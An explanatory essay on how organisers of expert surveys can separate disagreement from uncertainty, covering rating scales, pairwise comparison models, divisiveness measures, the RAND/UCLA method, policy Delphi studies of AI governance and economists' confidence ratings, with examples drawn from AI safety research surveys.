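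The standard error measures how far a mean would typically move if the organiser drew a new sample of the same size. One estimates it by dividing the variance by the number of raters and taking the square root. For mean importance, it is about 0.47 for robust architectures and 0.15 for latent capabilities. The two means differ by 0.46, but the standard error of that difference is 0.49, so a new sample could easily reverse their order. The evidence that latent capabilities is more tractable is somewhat better, with a difference of 0.92 and a standard error of 0.51. Both calculations assume that the raters were a random sample, but about one in ten of those invited took part, and they chose which categories to rate. An expert who thought a whole category worthless had little reason to select it, so the survey probably understates disagreement about some areas and overstates their merits.

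### What multiplying the means leaves out

The promise score also discards the connection between each expert's two ratings. Suppose four experts rate two areas. On the first area, two experts give a 5 for both importance and tractability, and the other two give a 1 for both. On the second, two experts give a 5 for importance and a 1 for tractability, and the other two do the reverse. All the means are 3, so both areas have a promise score of 9. If the organiser instead multiplied each expert's two ratings and averaged the products, the first area would score 13 and the second would score 5.

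The difference between the two methods is the covariance, which measures how far the experts who rate importance above average also rate tractability above average. It is largest when some experts rate a proposal very high on both and others rate it very low on both. Multiplying the means therefore tends to lower the scores of proposals that some experts rate highly on both.

Robust architectures has a promise score of 13.06. If the same 12 people answered both questions and their ratings were as strongly correlated as possible, multiplying each person's two ratings and averaging the results would give about 15.3. That would rank the area 26th if the other scores stayed the same. For latent capabilities, the largest possible change is from 18.59 to 18.75. The actual covariance for architectures could be smaller or even negative. The organisers could calculate it from the forms they already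 have.

### What happens to "don't know"

O'Brien and colleagues excluded "don't know" answers and skipped questions from the means. The published results show only how many people gave a rating, so readers cannot tell whether the others lacked an opinion or never reached the question.

How an organiser treats a missing answer can considerably affect the results of a small survey. Four people rated the tractability of the top-ranked area, but only three rated its importance. If an organiser counted the missing answer as a neutral 3, mean importance would fall from 5 to 4.5, the promise score would fall from 21.25 to 19.13, and the area would drop from 1st to joint 4th. This would be no better than leaving the answer out, because it treats ignorance as a middling opinion. Leaving the answer out also makes a hidden assumption that the missing expert would have rated the area much as the others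 did.

The ranking leaves out 29 of the 105 areas because too few people rated them. These include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, and all the work on systems other than language models. A funder who looks only at the ranking could mistake their absence for a low rating, so O'Brien and colleagues list the excluded areas separately. A funder interested in privacy would need to consult a different panel.

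News reports often give readers even less information about people without a clear opinion. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This appears to be the survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews, an online publication, carried out from 1 to 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow development, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report, gives matching figures.

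The answers in favour of slowing down or pausing add up to 54.9%, which fits the claim of "more than half". But the three reported answers add up to only 80.4%, and Playtech does not explain the other 19.6%. The percentages are consistent with 102 people answering this question: 40 for slowing down, 16 for a pause, 26 for the current pace and 20 unaccounted for. Those 20 may have wanted faster development, had no opinion, or chosen some neutral answer. The panel was fairly evenly divided if they all wanted to go faster, but if none of them had an opinion, 68% of those with a view wanted to slow down or pause.

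Tech Brew (2025) treated neutral answers more clearly in an article on a different survey of AI researchers. It reported that 51% thought AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as people at most tasks, while 24% disagreed and the rest (about 25%) were neutral. Excluding the neutral respondents would raise the share who agreed from 51% to 68%. Some of the neutral answers may still be "hidden don't know" answers.

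### Who answers, and what they have just read

A survey ahead of a 2026 summit on existential risk shows that the choice of respondents affects how much they agree. The organisers asked attendees whether the community working on such risks should give various problems more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They published the answers of the 59 people who gave permission. The clearest result was support for more work on the danger that people might use AI to seize power. Of the 59, 43 wanted more or much more, and the mean rating was +0.78.

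The mean rating for work on AI systems that might seize power themselves was −0.14, slightly towards fewer resources, but attendees differed according to when they expected AGI. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers found this split by comparing the ratings with answers to another question in the same survey. Any organiser can do the same without asking about confidence. Here, a factual belief about when AGI will arrive may explain much of the disagreement.

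Critics of the survey noted that its wording could be read in two ways. Attendees could imagine a larger total budget and ask for more work on every problem, or they could imagine a fixed budget, in which case they had to take resources from some problems to give more to others. A negative rating might therefore mean that an attendee thought the problem was overfunded, or only that she thought something else was more neglected.

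They also objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared much of their outlook, so agreement among the attendees was little evidence of what AI safety researchers as a whole believed. The organisers accepted that a summit on existential risk would attract people worried about it, but thought the results captured a wide range of views. These points can both be true, because the panel disagreed a good deal about where resources should go, but people who consider AGI remote or the risk small had less reason to attend, which narrowed the range of views on those two questions.

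Another concern is that memos may have influenced attendees before they answered the survey. The organisers circulated the memos before the summit, and some argued for more attention to people seizing power with AI, the cause that ranked highest. The organisers replied that attendees' own votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos or the full agenda. If the memos did influence the answers, attendees would have agreed partly because they had read the same material. The organisers could have tested this by recording when each person answered and comparing early responses with late ones.

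The summit survey also asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. In a discussion of the results, one reader argued that the survey understated the range of opinion, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Another reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's range describes one person's uncertainty, while the range of 2031 to 2036 describes disagreement among many people's central estimates.

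## Surveys that ask experts to compare proposals in pairs

If experts only have to say which of two proposals is better, it doesn't matter that some of them give 5s freely and others rarely do. But there are many more possible questions. The 105 research areas that O'Brien and colleagues listed would make 5,460 pairs. Each expert therefore judges a small share of the pairs, and the organiser needs a statistical model to turn the answers into a ranking.

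### How choices become a ranking

One of the best-known models is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proposal a positive number, its worth. The probability that an expert chooses X over Y is

P(X over Y) = w_X / (w_X + w_Y),

where w_X and w_Y are the two worths. If X has a worth of 3 and Y a worth of 1, experts should choose X three times out of four. The organiser finds the worths that make the observed choices most probable and ranks the proposals by them. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, which Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered in 1952.

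The formula also gives odds for pairs that nobody compared. The odds of X over Y are w_X to w_Y, so if experts choose X over Y at odds of 3 to 1 and Y over Z at 2 to 1, they should choose X over Z at 6 to 1.

A proposal's worth reflects how often it wins comparisons, not how much good it would do. Suppose 8 of 20 experts think a risky proposal is a hundred times as valuable as a safe one, and the other 12 think it has no value. The risky proposal loses 12 votes to 8, and it would lose by the same margin if its supporters thought it only slightly better.

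### Why an even vote is ambiguous

Suppose the foundation asks its 20 experts to choose between A, which they all confidently rate 3, and B, which they also rate 3 but know little about. Unless they prefer the safer option, they have no reason to choose one over the other, so the vote will probably be close to 10–10. When the choice is between A and C, the ten experts who are sure that C is a 5 choose C and the ten who are sure that it is a 1 choose A, so this vote is also 10–10. A model fitted only to these votes gives A, B and C about the same worth.

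The Bradley–Terry model uses a single set of worths for the whole panel and treats choices as independent given those worths. Birnbaum (2013), writing about models of people who make errors when they choose, points out that independence can fail when people have different true preferences. For example, an expert who chooses C over A will very probably choose C over other middling proposals too.

C's results against other proposals can therefore reveal the split. If every expert gives one proposal a 4 and another a 2, C still gets ten votes against each. B would lose most votes against the first and win most against the second, as the model predicts for a proposal of middling worth. If a proposal gets half of the votes against every opponent, either the experts are firmly split into two camps over it or they guess whenever it appears.

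### Asking the same question twice

A retest can distinguish firm camps from guesswork. Let p_i be the probability that expert i chooses C over A, and assume that her two answers are independent given p_i, so that her first answer does not influence her second. Count a choice of C as 1 and a choice of A as 0. She chooses C both times with probability p_i², so the expected share of the panel that does so is the average of p_i². The covariance of the two answers across experts is this average minus the square of the average answer:

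covariance = average of p_i² − (average of p_i)² = variance of p_i.

The covariance is zero if all the experts have the same p_i, and it grows as their p_i values become more different. It is the part of the variance in a single vote that comes from differences between experts, so it corresponds to the disagreement part of the total spread.

The share of experts who repeat their choice is easier to read. Each expert repeats hers with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)². If m is the average of p_i and V is its variance, the average over the panel is

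1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2V.

| Panel | Chance that an expert chooses C | Expected vote | V | Share who repeat their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 for everyone | 50–50 | 0 | 50% |
| Two camps | 0.9 for half, 0.1 for half | 50–50 | 0.16 | 82% |
| One-sided | 0.9 for everyone | 90–10 | 0 | 82% |

The one-sided panel has the same repeat rate as the panel with two camps but no disagreement, so the organiser also has to look at the vote. Four experts would be far too few for this test, but with 20 experts and an even vote, the foundation could conclude that there are two camps if at least 14 experts repeat their choice. This rule would give the wrong answer about 6% of the time if the panel were undecided, and about 5% of the time if the panel had the two camps in the table.

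A high repeat rate doesn't show that experts are sure about the outcome. Someone who thinks there is a 55% chance that D is better than A may choose D every time because it is her best guess. Experts who disagree about D could then repeat their choices as consistently as those who disagree about C. A retest can distinguish an undecided panel from a divided one, but the foundation would have to ask about confidence to find out whether experts are less sure about D than about C.

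### Remembered answers

Experts who remember their first answer may repeat it to appear consistent. If a share r of the panel does this and the rest would repeat their choice at a rate R, the observed rate is r + (1 − r)R. An undecided panel (R = 50%) in which 64% of the experts copy their first answer therefore has a repeat rate of 82%, the same as the two camps. To reduce this effect, the organiser can put many other questions between the two askings or wait a few weeks, but after a long wait some experts will have changed their minds for good reasons. The organiser should also randomise which proposal appears on the left, because an undecided expert who always picks that one would otherwise appear to have a firm preference.

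People do not always repeat an answer they remember giving. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) cites an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which people faced the same choice several times in a row and still varied their answers. If undecided experts vary their answers on purpose, fewer than half of them may choose the same proposal when a pair is repeated.

*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites evidence that people faced with the same risky choice twice choose the same option about 75–85% of the time on average. If everyone had a firm preference and made mistakes equally often, 8–15% of the answers would be mistakes. But preferences may also change with circumstances, and an average over many choices is a poor benchmark for one close vote.

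### Allowing ties

A simpler method is to let experts answer that two proposals are equally good. Twenty experts might then all call A and B equal, but still split 10–10 between A and C. Statisticians can include ties in the ranking by using Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which *The number of potential winners in Bradley-Terry model in random environment* (2015) lists among its references.

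A tie has the same ambiguity as a 3 on a rating scale, so the organiser could offer "about equal" and "cannot tell" as separate answers.

### Measuring divisiveness from rankings

When each expert ranks all the proposals, an organiser can look for camps without asking anything twice. Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, start with a proposal a and a rival b. They split the voters into those who prefer a to b and those who prefer b to a, and calculate a's score in each group. One score they use is the share of the other proposals that a voter ranks below a, averaged over the group. The divisiveness of a is the gap between the two groups' scores, averaged over every possible rival:

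A proposal's divisiveness is the average, across all the other proposals it is compared with, of the absolute difference between its score among experts who prefer it and its score among experts who prefer the other proposal.

If half of the voters rank the proposals in one order and the other half in the reverse order, the proposals at the two ends get a divisiveness of 1, the maximum. If all the voters put a proposal in the same position, its divisiveness is 0.

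Random rankings produce a fairly high figure. A voter who happens to rank a above b has a two in three chance of ranking a above any third proposal as well, while someone who ranks b above a has only a one in three chance. With m proposals, the expected divisiveness of each one is therefore

(m + 1) / (3(m − 1)),

or about 0.37 for 20 proposals. Colley and colleagues give 1/(m − 1), which counts only the comparison with b itself. For three proposals, going through the six possible orders gives 2/3, not 1/2. An organiser who relied on their figure could easily mistake noise for a split.

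The basic measure ignores the size of the groups, so Colley and colleagues add a parameter that gives more weight to even splits. In their example with ten voters and six proposals, nine voters rank one proposal first and one voter ranks it last. Full weighting lowers its divisiveness from 1 to 0.36. Another proposal, which half of the voters rank second and the other half second to last, falls only from 0.49 to 0.41, which makes it the more divisive of the two. A funder looking for ideas with a single strong supporter would leave the weighting out.

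Missing answers are a serious problem for this measure, and few experts would rank 105 research areas in full. In simulations with 100 voters and more than ten proposals, Colley and colleagues found that deleting 10–20% of the comparisons changed the ranking of the proposals by divisiveness so much that its correlation with the original ranking fell below 0.5.

### French and Brazilian political proposals

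*Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) applied the unweighted measure to proposals from that year's presidential candidates, 120 in France and 67 in Brazil. Visitors to the study's websites built their own government programmes by approving proposals and putting them in order. Fewer than 2,000 people took part in France and about 750 in Brazil. The participants were self-selected citizens, not experts. They were mostly men and tended to be highly educated and left-wing.

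How often a proposal won was only weakly related to how divisive it was. Win rates explained less than 3% of the variation in divisiveness in France and about 12% in Brazil. The most divisive French proposals included a constituent assembly to found a Sixth Republic, which ranked 11th by win rate, and the restoration of a national school of administration, which ranked 117th.

However, noise could explain much of the French scores. The five most divisive proposals scored between 50.6% and 53.6%. If participants had sorted five proposals per screen at random and seen each proposal only once, every proposal would have scored about 50%. Seeing a proposal several times would lower that figure, but shorter lists would raise it, and French participants ranked only the proposals they had already approved. Outright opponents of a proposal therefore had no effect on its score. When Navarrete and colleagues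 replaced win rates with scores from Elo, a chess rating system, the new order of divisiveness was almost unrelated to the original.

Their comparison of left-wing and right-wing participants is more convincing, because those groups do not depend on the answers under study. Leaving the Schengen agreements to restore French border control won 65% of its comparisons among right-wing participants and 27% among left-wing ones. In Brazil, more privatisation ranked 52nd of 67 overall, but it was the right's top priority, with a win rate of 75% against 12% on the left. Organisers of expert surveys could group respondents by discipline or employer in the same way.

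Participants who sorted the same pair twice gave the same order 79% of the time in France and 89% in Brazil, where the figure leaves out answers of "equal". Both figures average over all the repeated pairs, including those on which nearly everyone agreed, so they can't show whether the close votes came from participants with firm, opposing preferences. Navarrete and colleagues would need repeat rates for the close pairs alone to find out, but their websites rarely showed anyone the same pair twice.

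### Asking how many times better

An expert can also say how much better one proposal is than another, which a simple vote doesn't record. In *estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, Jonas Moss argues that making such a comparison is a more concrete problem than stating a proposal's value outright.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere 2022), six researchers compared 15 pieces of research in pairs, giving answers such as "10 times as valuable". The works ranged from a forum comment to Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers ranked them in fairly similar orders but disagreed about how much more valuable one work was than another. One researcher put the gap between the most and least valuable works at about 5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while another put it at nearly 13.

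The answers also show how consistent each researcher was. One researcher valued work A at twice work B, B at 100 times C, and C at twice D. A should then have been worth 400 times D, but when he compared the two directly, he put it at 33 times. This check doesn't require asking the same question twice, so memory of earlier answers is less of a problem. However, it measures noise in a researcher's answers rather than his uncertainty, since he could be perfectly consistent and still very unsure.

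The researchers could give only single numbers, so their answers went into the averages as exact ratios, with no record of their uncertainty. One of them, Linch Zhang, commented afterwards that he had very little intuition for the impact of research he had not thought about deeply, because so much depended on whether specific events followed.

Sempere's later study, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), added ranges. Six researchers estimated the value of nine grants from a large charitable funder, mostly with 90% intervals. Five of them used two methods. One compared grants in pairs, and the other compared each grant with a reference grant in its category. In 19 of 45 cases, the two intervals a researcher gave for the same grant did not overlap. Either many of these intervals were too narrow, or the two methods led people to think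 about different things.

After an hour's discussion, the researchers gave these intervals for a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, in units that made the nine grants worth about 100 in total:

| Researcher | Interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 48 to 90 |
| 3 | −16 to 54 |
| 4 | 41 to 124 |
| 5 | 23 to 233 (an 80% interval) |
| 6 | 20 to 180 |

Researcher 1 was far less certain than researcher 2, while researchers 2 and 3 disagreed about whether the grant could plausibly have done harm. Sempere describes the final estimates as mostly in agreement because their intervals overlap. However, all six intervals share only the values from 48 to 54, and very wide intervals overlap with almost anything.

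He also notes that he may not have made clear whether he wanted each grant's actual value or its expected value, the average over everything that might have happened. A researcher estimating the expected value could have given a narrow range while remaining very unsure what the grant had achieved.

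## Surveys that take a rating and a statement of confidence

Sempere's researchers had to produce a range for nearly every grant. A quicker method is to ask each expert for a single rating and a number for how confident she is in it. The foundation's experts would presumably report high confidence in their ratings of A and C and low confidence in those of B and D. The foundation could then tell all four proposals apart, but only if the experts mean the same thing by confidence.

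### The Chicago panel of economists

The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business runs one of the best-known surveys of this kind, a panel of economists formerly called the IGM panel and now the Clark Center panel. Members rate their agreement with a short statement about economic policy on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle. They can also decline to give an opinion. Those who answer rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

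Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the answers of 41 economists to 80 questions up to October 2012. They looked at whether the profession had split into camps and found very little sign of it. Only 6% of the answers opposed the consensus, and 32 of the questions had no such answers.

That result depends on Gordon and Dahl's decision not to count "uncertain" as a departure from the consensus. One statement was that the Federal Reserve's new policies of 2011 would raise economic growth by at least 1% in 2012. Of the panel, 41% were uncertain, 37% disagreed and 17% strongly disagreed. Nobody agreed, so the question counts as one without disagreement, although "uncertain" was the most common single answer. Gordon and Dahl also tried combining "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", then counting every answer that differed from the most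 common one. This raised the share from 6% to 30%.

An "uncertain" vote may also be closer to "don't know" than to a middling opinion. Gordon and Dahl pooled "uncertain" with "no opinion" because the two answers had very similar correlations with the other things they measured about the economists and the questions.

Experts expressed less doubt and disagreed less on questions with a large academic literature than on questions on which nobody had published. The share of "uncertain" answers was 25 percentage points lower, the share of answers against the consensus was 8 percentage points lower, and average confidence was 1.14 points higher. The spread of answers can still mislead on any one question, however.

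The panel split most evenly over a May 2012 statement that new technology for fracking, a method of extracting natural gas, would lower energy costs, make American industry more competitive and so significantly stimulate exports. Roughly a third agreed, a third disagreed, and a third were uncertain or had no opinion. Gordon and Dahl don't report the confidence figures for this question, but invented figures can show what they would add. Suppose 14 economists agreed and 14 disagreed.

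| Invented case | Average confidence of those who agreed | Average confidence of those who disagreed | Share for "agree" after weighting by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Two groups with hunches | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| One firm camp | 8 | 4 | 67% |

The votes are 14 to 14 in every case. The confidence figures distinguish the case where both sides are confident from the one where both are voting on hunches, much as they would distinguish C from D. But if the organiser uses the figures only to weight the votes, those first two cases give the same result, because doubling everyone's confidence leaves each side's share of the weighted vote unchanged. She should publish each side's average confidence alongside the votes.

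Even then, a reader could not be sure what the economists were confident about. The fracking statement contains several claims, and someone might be certain that energy costs would fall but doubt that exports would grow much. The confidence figure also partly repeats information in the vote, since panel members tend to report more confidence when they choose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

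### The "uncertain" label in the RAND/UCLA method

Doctors who judge medical procedures by the RAND/UCLA method do not state their confidence, but many of their verdicts are labelled "uncertain". Researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the method in the 1980s because clinical trials rarely cover the full range of patients whom doctors see. Panel members read a review of the evidence and then rate the procedure for each type of patient on a long, specific list. The scale runs from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms), ignoring cost. They rate everything again after a meeting.

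*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out how the organiser turns the ratings into a label. A procedure is "appropriate" for a type of patient if the median rating is 7 to 9, "uncertain" if it is 4 to 6, and "inappropriate" if it is 1 to 3. But if the panel disagrees, the label is "uncertain" whatever the median. Under the usual rule, a nine-member panel disagrees if at least three members rate the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

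The following panels are invented.

| Panel | Ratings | Median | Disagreement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | no | uncertain |
| Evenly split | 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 5 | yes | uncertain |
| Mostly in favour | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | yes | uncertain |
| Mostly against | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 9, 9 | 2 | no | inappropriate |

A doctor who sees only the labels cannot tell the first three panels apart. If the organiser also publishes whether each panel disagreed, the doctor can at least distinguish the middling panel from the two split ones. The moderator of the meeting needs this information too, because a split may have a simple cause. Fitch and colleagues give the example of a category of "mild angina" (chest pain from heart disease) that covers two classes of patient, so some panel members rate with one class in mind and some with the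 other. The moderator can divide the category and ask for new ratings. In another of their examples, the cardiologists favour widening an artery with a balloon while the heart surgeons think it highly inappropriate, and that disagreement may well remain however the category is reworded.

The disagreement flag can't show why the middling panel chose 5. Fitch and colleagues say that a 5 can mean either that the harms and benefits are about equal or that the doctor can't make the judgment. They also suggest that "uncertain" verdicts can help show where new clinical trials would be most valuable, but that depends on which of the two the doctors meant, as it does with pilots for A and B. For the foundation's four proposals, the flag would add nothing to a count of the ratings.

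The rule can also hide strong minority support. On the panel that was mostly against, two of the nine doctors gave a 9, the highest rating, but the label is the same as if all nine had given a 2. If the doctor who gave a 3 had given a 9 instead, the label would have changed to "uncertain".

Fitch and colleagues describe a newer rule that works for panels of any size. The organiser finds the ratings at the 30th and 70th percentiles, and the panel disagrees if the distance between them is greater than

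2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of their midpoint from 5).

In one example, eight of 12 doctors give ratings from 1 to 3 and the other four give a 7 or an 8. Under the older rule, a panel of this size disagrees if at least four members are at each end of the scale, so the procedure is labelled "uncertain". Under the newer rule, the two percentiles are 2.3 and 5.8, a distance of 3.5. Their midpoint is 4.05, which is 0.95 from the middle of the scale, so the limit for the distance is about 3.78. The distance is below the limit, so the panel does not disagree, and its median of 3 makes the procedure "inappropriate".

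Fitch and colleagues think the newer rule generally gives more sensible results. In this case, they question whether a panel really disagrees when two thirds of its members give ratings at the low end. Their view is reasonable when a doctor must decide what to do for a patient. A funder looking for proposals that most experts rate low but some rate high should keep the older rule or, better still, look at the ratings themselves.

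Some users of the method have changed the labels. A committee at the University of Pennsylvania that rates diagnostic procedures adds "with disagreement" to its middle category when most members' ratings deviate from the median. It then prints a score of 5 whatever the median was, so readers can tell that members disagreed but not which way the committee leaned. *Definition of Consensus*, an appendix to a medical survey that follows the RAND manual, is even less clear. It uses "uncertain" both for scores from 4 to 6 and for any failure to reach consensus, and it uses "disagreement" for scores from 1 to 3, even though a panel could give those scores unanimously.

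### The policy Delphi

Delphi surveys, which question experts in rounds, usually aim for consensus. In 1970, the American researcher Murray Turoff proposed a different version, the policy Delphi. Hsu and Sandford, in *The Delphi Technique*, describe it as a way to generate the strongest possible opposing views for policymakers to consider. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, explain why consensus would be the wrong aim. They write that a policy question has no overall experts, "only advocates and referees", because the answer depends on conflicting goals and values as well as on facts.

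Turoff's design is usually described as having separate scales for desirability, feasibility, importance and confidence. Separate scales are useful because two experts can give a proposal the same low rating for different reasons. One may think it would do harm, while the other would welcome it but expects governments to block it, and an organiser with a single scale would count them as agreeing.

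In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a policy Delphi to study how Europe should govern AI. They invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and European institutions. Between April and June 2024, 22 of the experts answered a first questionnaire and 19 answered a second. Twelve answered both, so 29 people took part in all. In the second questionnaire, the researchers asked new questions instead of asking the experts to revise their first answers.

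The study dropped the confidence scale and had experts rate probability, desirability, importance and agreement, each from 1 to 5. Ojanen and colleagues mention feasibility when they describe their method, but in the questionnaire experts rated how likely each development was. A policy can be feasible but unlikely, for instance if governments could adopt it but do not want to.

The experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues rated strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade as very desirable (mean 4.38), but gave them a mean of only 2.91 for probability. Citizen panels and similar mechanisms in the European Union scored 4.14 for desirability and 2.82 for probability. A single overall rating might have placed both ideas near the middle and hidden how much the experts wanted them.

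A probability rating does not show how confident an expert is, especially on a scale whose middle point is "neutral". Experts might choose "neutral" because they believe an event has a 50% chance or because they have no idea. Ojanen and colleagues also measured consensus by pooling neighbouring answers. When experts rated the statement that safety concerns would soon lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models, 41% answered "unlikely" and another 41% answered "neutral". The study reports this as a high level of consensus (82%), though half of those experts had not taken a side.

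The proposal for a new international scientific body for AI divided experts most in the second round. They rated how important such a body could be for global cooperation, and their 19 answers had a mean of 3.42, a median of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.57. As with O'Brien and colleagues' ratings, one can work backwards from these figures and the published interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) to the possible sets of answers. Only three sets fit, and each contains exactly one neutral answer. Between 10 and 12 experts thought that the body could be important, and between six and eight thought that it would be unimportant.

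This proposal looks divisive, but without a confidence scale we can't tell whether the experts on each side were sure or had only hunches. They may also have had different bodies in mind. The questionnaire gave two examples: an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research, and an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, which carries out research. An expert could easily want one and not the other.

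The experts could explain each rating in a comment box, and Ojanen and colleagues found these comments valuable on the more controversial questions. In one comment, an academic called for a "proper CERN for AI" with €100 billion over ten years. Comments like this can show that an expert holds a strong opinion, but an organiser can't assume that those who leave the box empty are unsure.

### What a confidence number means

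A confidence scale alone would not have settled the matter, because someone who reports a confidence of 8 may mean that she trusts her vote, knows the field well, or could estimate the outcome within a narrow range. One of these can be true without the others, as the statement about the Federal Reserve shows.

Suppose one economist expects the policies to raise growth by 1%, with a bell-curve distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1. Her estimate is precise, but it lies exactly on the statement's threshold, so she gives the statement a 50% chance of being true and votes "uncertain". A colleague expects an increase of only 0.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The threshold is two standard deviations above his estimate, so he gives the statement a chance of about 2% and votes "strongly disagree". He has good reason to report high confidence in his vote, although he is much less certain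 than she is about the size of the effect.

It is hard to say what number the first economist should report. She could report a 1 because she thinks the statement is as likely to be false as true, a 9 because she knows the size of the effect so precisely, or a 10 because "uncertain" is clearly the right vote for her. An expert who knows that nobody has tried proposal B faces the same difficulty, because she can be very confident that the answer is unknown.

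People in the Chicago data also seem to use the scale differently. Economists with a doctorate from Chicago reported 1.51 points more confidence than otherwise similar economists with a doctorate from Berkeley, a larger gap than the 1.14 points Gordon and Dahl found between questions with a large literature and questions with none. Men were 0.33 points more confident than women, and people who had worked in Washington were 0.49 points more confident than those who had not. Specialists in the topic reported 0.68 points more confidence than other economists, as one would expect if some members were rating their knowledge of the field.

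An expert's general confidence can also affect their votes. Gordon and Dahl calculated each economist's average confidence on all the other questions, as a measure of personality. Economists whose average was one point higher were 1.7 percentage points less likely to answer "uncertain" and one percentage point more likely to reject the consensus, a noticeable increase on a base rate of 6%. An organiser who weights votes by confidence therefore gives extra weight to people who dissent more often, whether or not they know more about the question.

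If every expert rates many proposals, the organiser can subtract each expert's average confidence from their individual confidence figures. A 6 is a sign of doubt from someone who usually reports 8, but of unusual conviction from someone who usually reports 4. This correction also removes real differences between people. An expert who knows the whole field thoroughly should be more confident than a newcomer, but after the correction both have an average of zero.

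### Wording that would make it usable

Linstone and Turoff describe a better set of questions from John Williamson, a medical researcher at Johns Hopkins University. He asked doctors for their best estimate of a number, such as how common a disease was, and for a low and a high value that would shock them. He also asked how confident they were in the estimate and whether it came from a particular source, such as an article they had read. He therefore measured the range around an estimate separately from the doctor's confidence in it and the evidence behind it.

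The word "shock" is the weak point, because people differ in how easily they are shocked. If two doctors have the same bell-curve beliefs, but one sets each end of her range so that she sees a 1% chance of the true figure lying beyond it and the other uses 10%, the first doctor's range will be about 1.8 times as wide. The organiser can avoid this by stating the percentages, for example by asking for a value that the true figure has a one in ten chance of exceeding.

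For a survey with ratings from 1 to 5, the simplest option may be to replace the confidence scale with a question about the decision. The foundation funds only proposals it believes are a 4 or better, so it could ask: "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that this proposal would deserve a 4 or a 5 if you knew all its effects?" Suppose the experts on B consider all five scores equally likely, and those on D hold the beliefs described earlier, with 40% on the score they favour and the rest spread over the others.

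| Proposal | Answers from the 20 experts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | all near 0% | near 0% |
| B | all 40% | 40% |
| C | ten near 100%, ten near 0% | 50% |
| D | ten 55%, ten 35% | 45% |

This one question separates all four proposals. It also shows that the two groups on D are not far apart, which their 5s and 1s hid. The foundation would have to define a 4 in terms of measurable effects, such as deaths prevented per million dollars. Otherwise, experts with different values would give different chances even if they expected the same results. With a measurable definition, the foundation can eventually check whether proposals given a 40% chance succeed about 40% of the time. Nobody can check "8 out of 10 confident" this way, because the phrase does not correspond to any particular frequency.

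*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that some experts think it wrong to state their uncertainty explicitly, because doing so conveys more precision than is warranted. An organiser can partly address this objection by accepting answers rounded to the nearest 10%.

The survey organiser should ask about knowledge separately. An expert may put a programme's chance of success at 40% because she has studied twenty similar programmes, eight of which succeeded, or because she knows almost nothing and 40% seemed a safe answer. The organiser could ask, "Have you worked on this subject, read research on it, or neither?" The answers are easier to compare between people than self-ratings of expertise from 1 to 10.

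Williamson also included questions whose answers he could check later. In 1970, about 50 doctors connected with the Philips company's medical programme in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, estimated how many of its male employees were absent through sickness over various periods. When the company's records became available three months later, 12 of the 16 estimates proved to be within 10% of the true figure and the other four within 30%. Before relying on experts' confidence about untried proposals, an organiser could use such questions to check whether those who report the most confidence also make the smallest errors.

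## Forecasting panels that ask for full probability distributions

If the foundation asks for the chance that a proposal deserves a 4 or a 5, it learns one point on each expert's distribution. Forecasters on two long-running economic panels give their whole distributions. They answer much the same questions every quarter, and the actual figures for inflation and growth are published later, so researchers can test whether disagreement rises and falls with uncertainty and whether the forecasters were as accurate as they claimed.

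### The American and European surveys

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Anonymous forecasters from business and finance give a point forecast (a single number) for inflation or growth, then divide 100% probability among a fixed set of ranges, or bins. In the 1990s the inflation question had ten bins: one for below zero, eight each one percentage point wide, and one for 8% or more.

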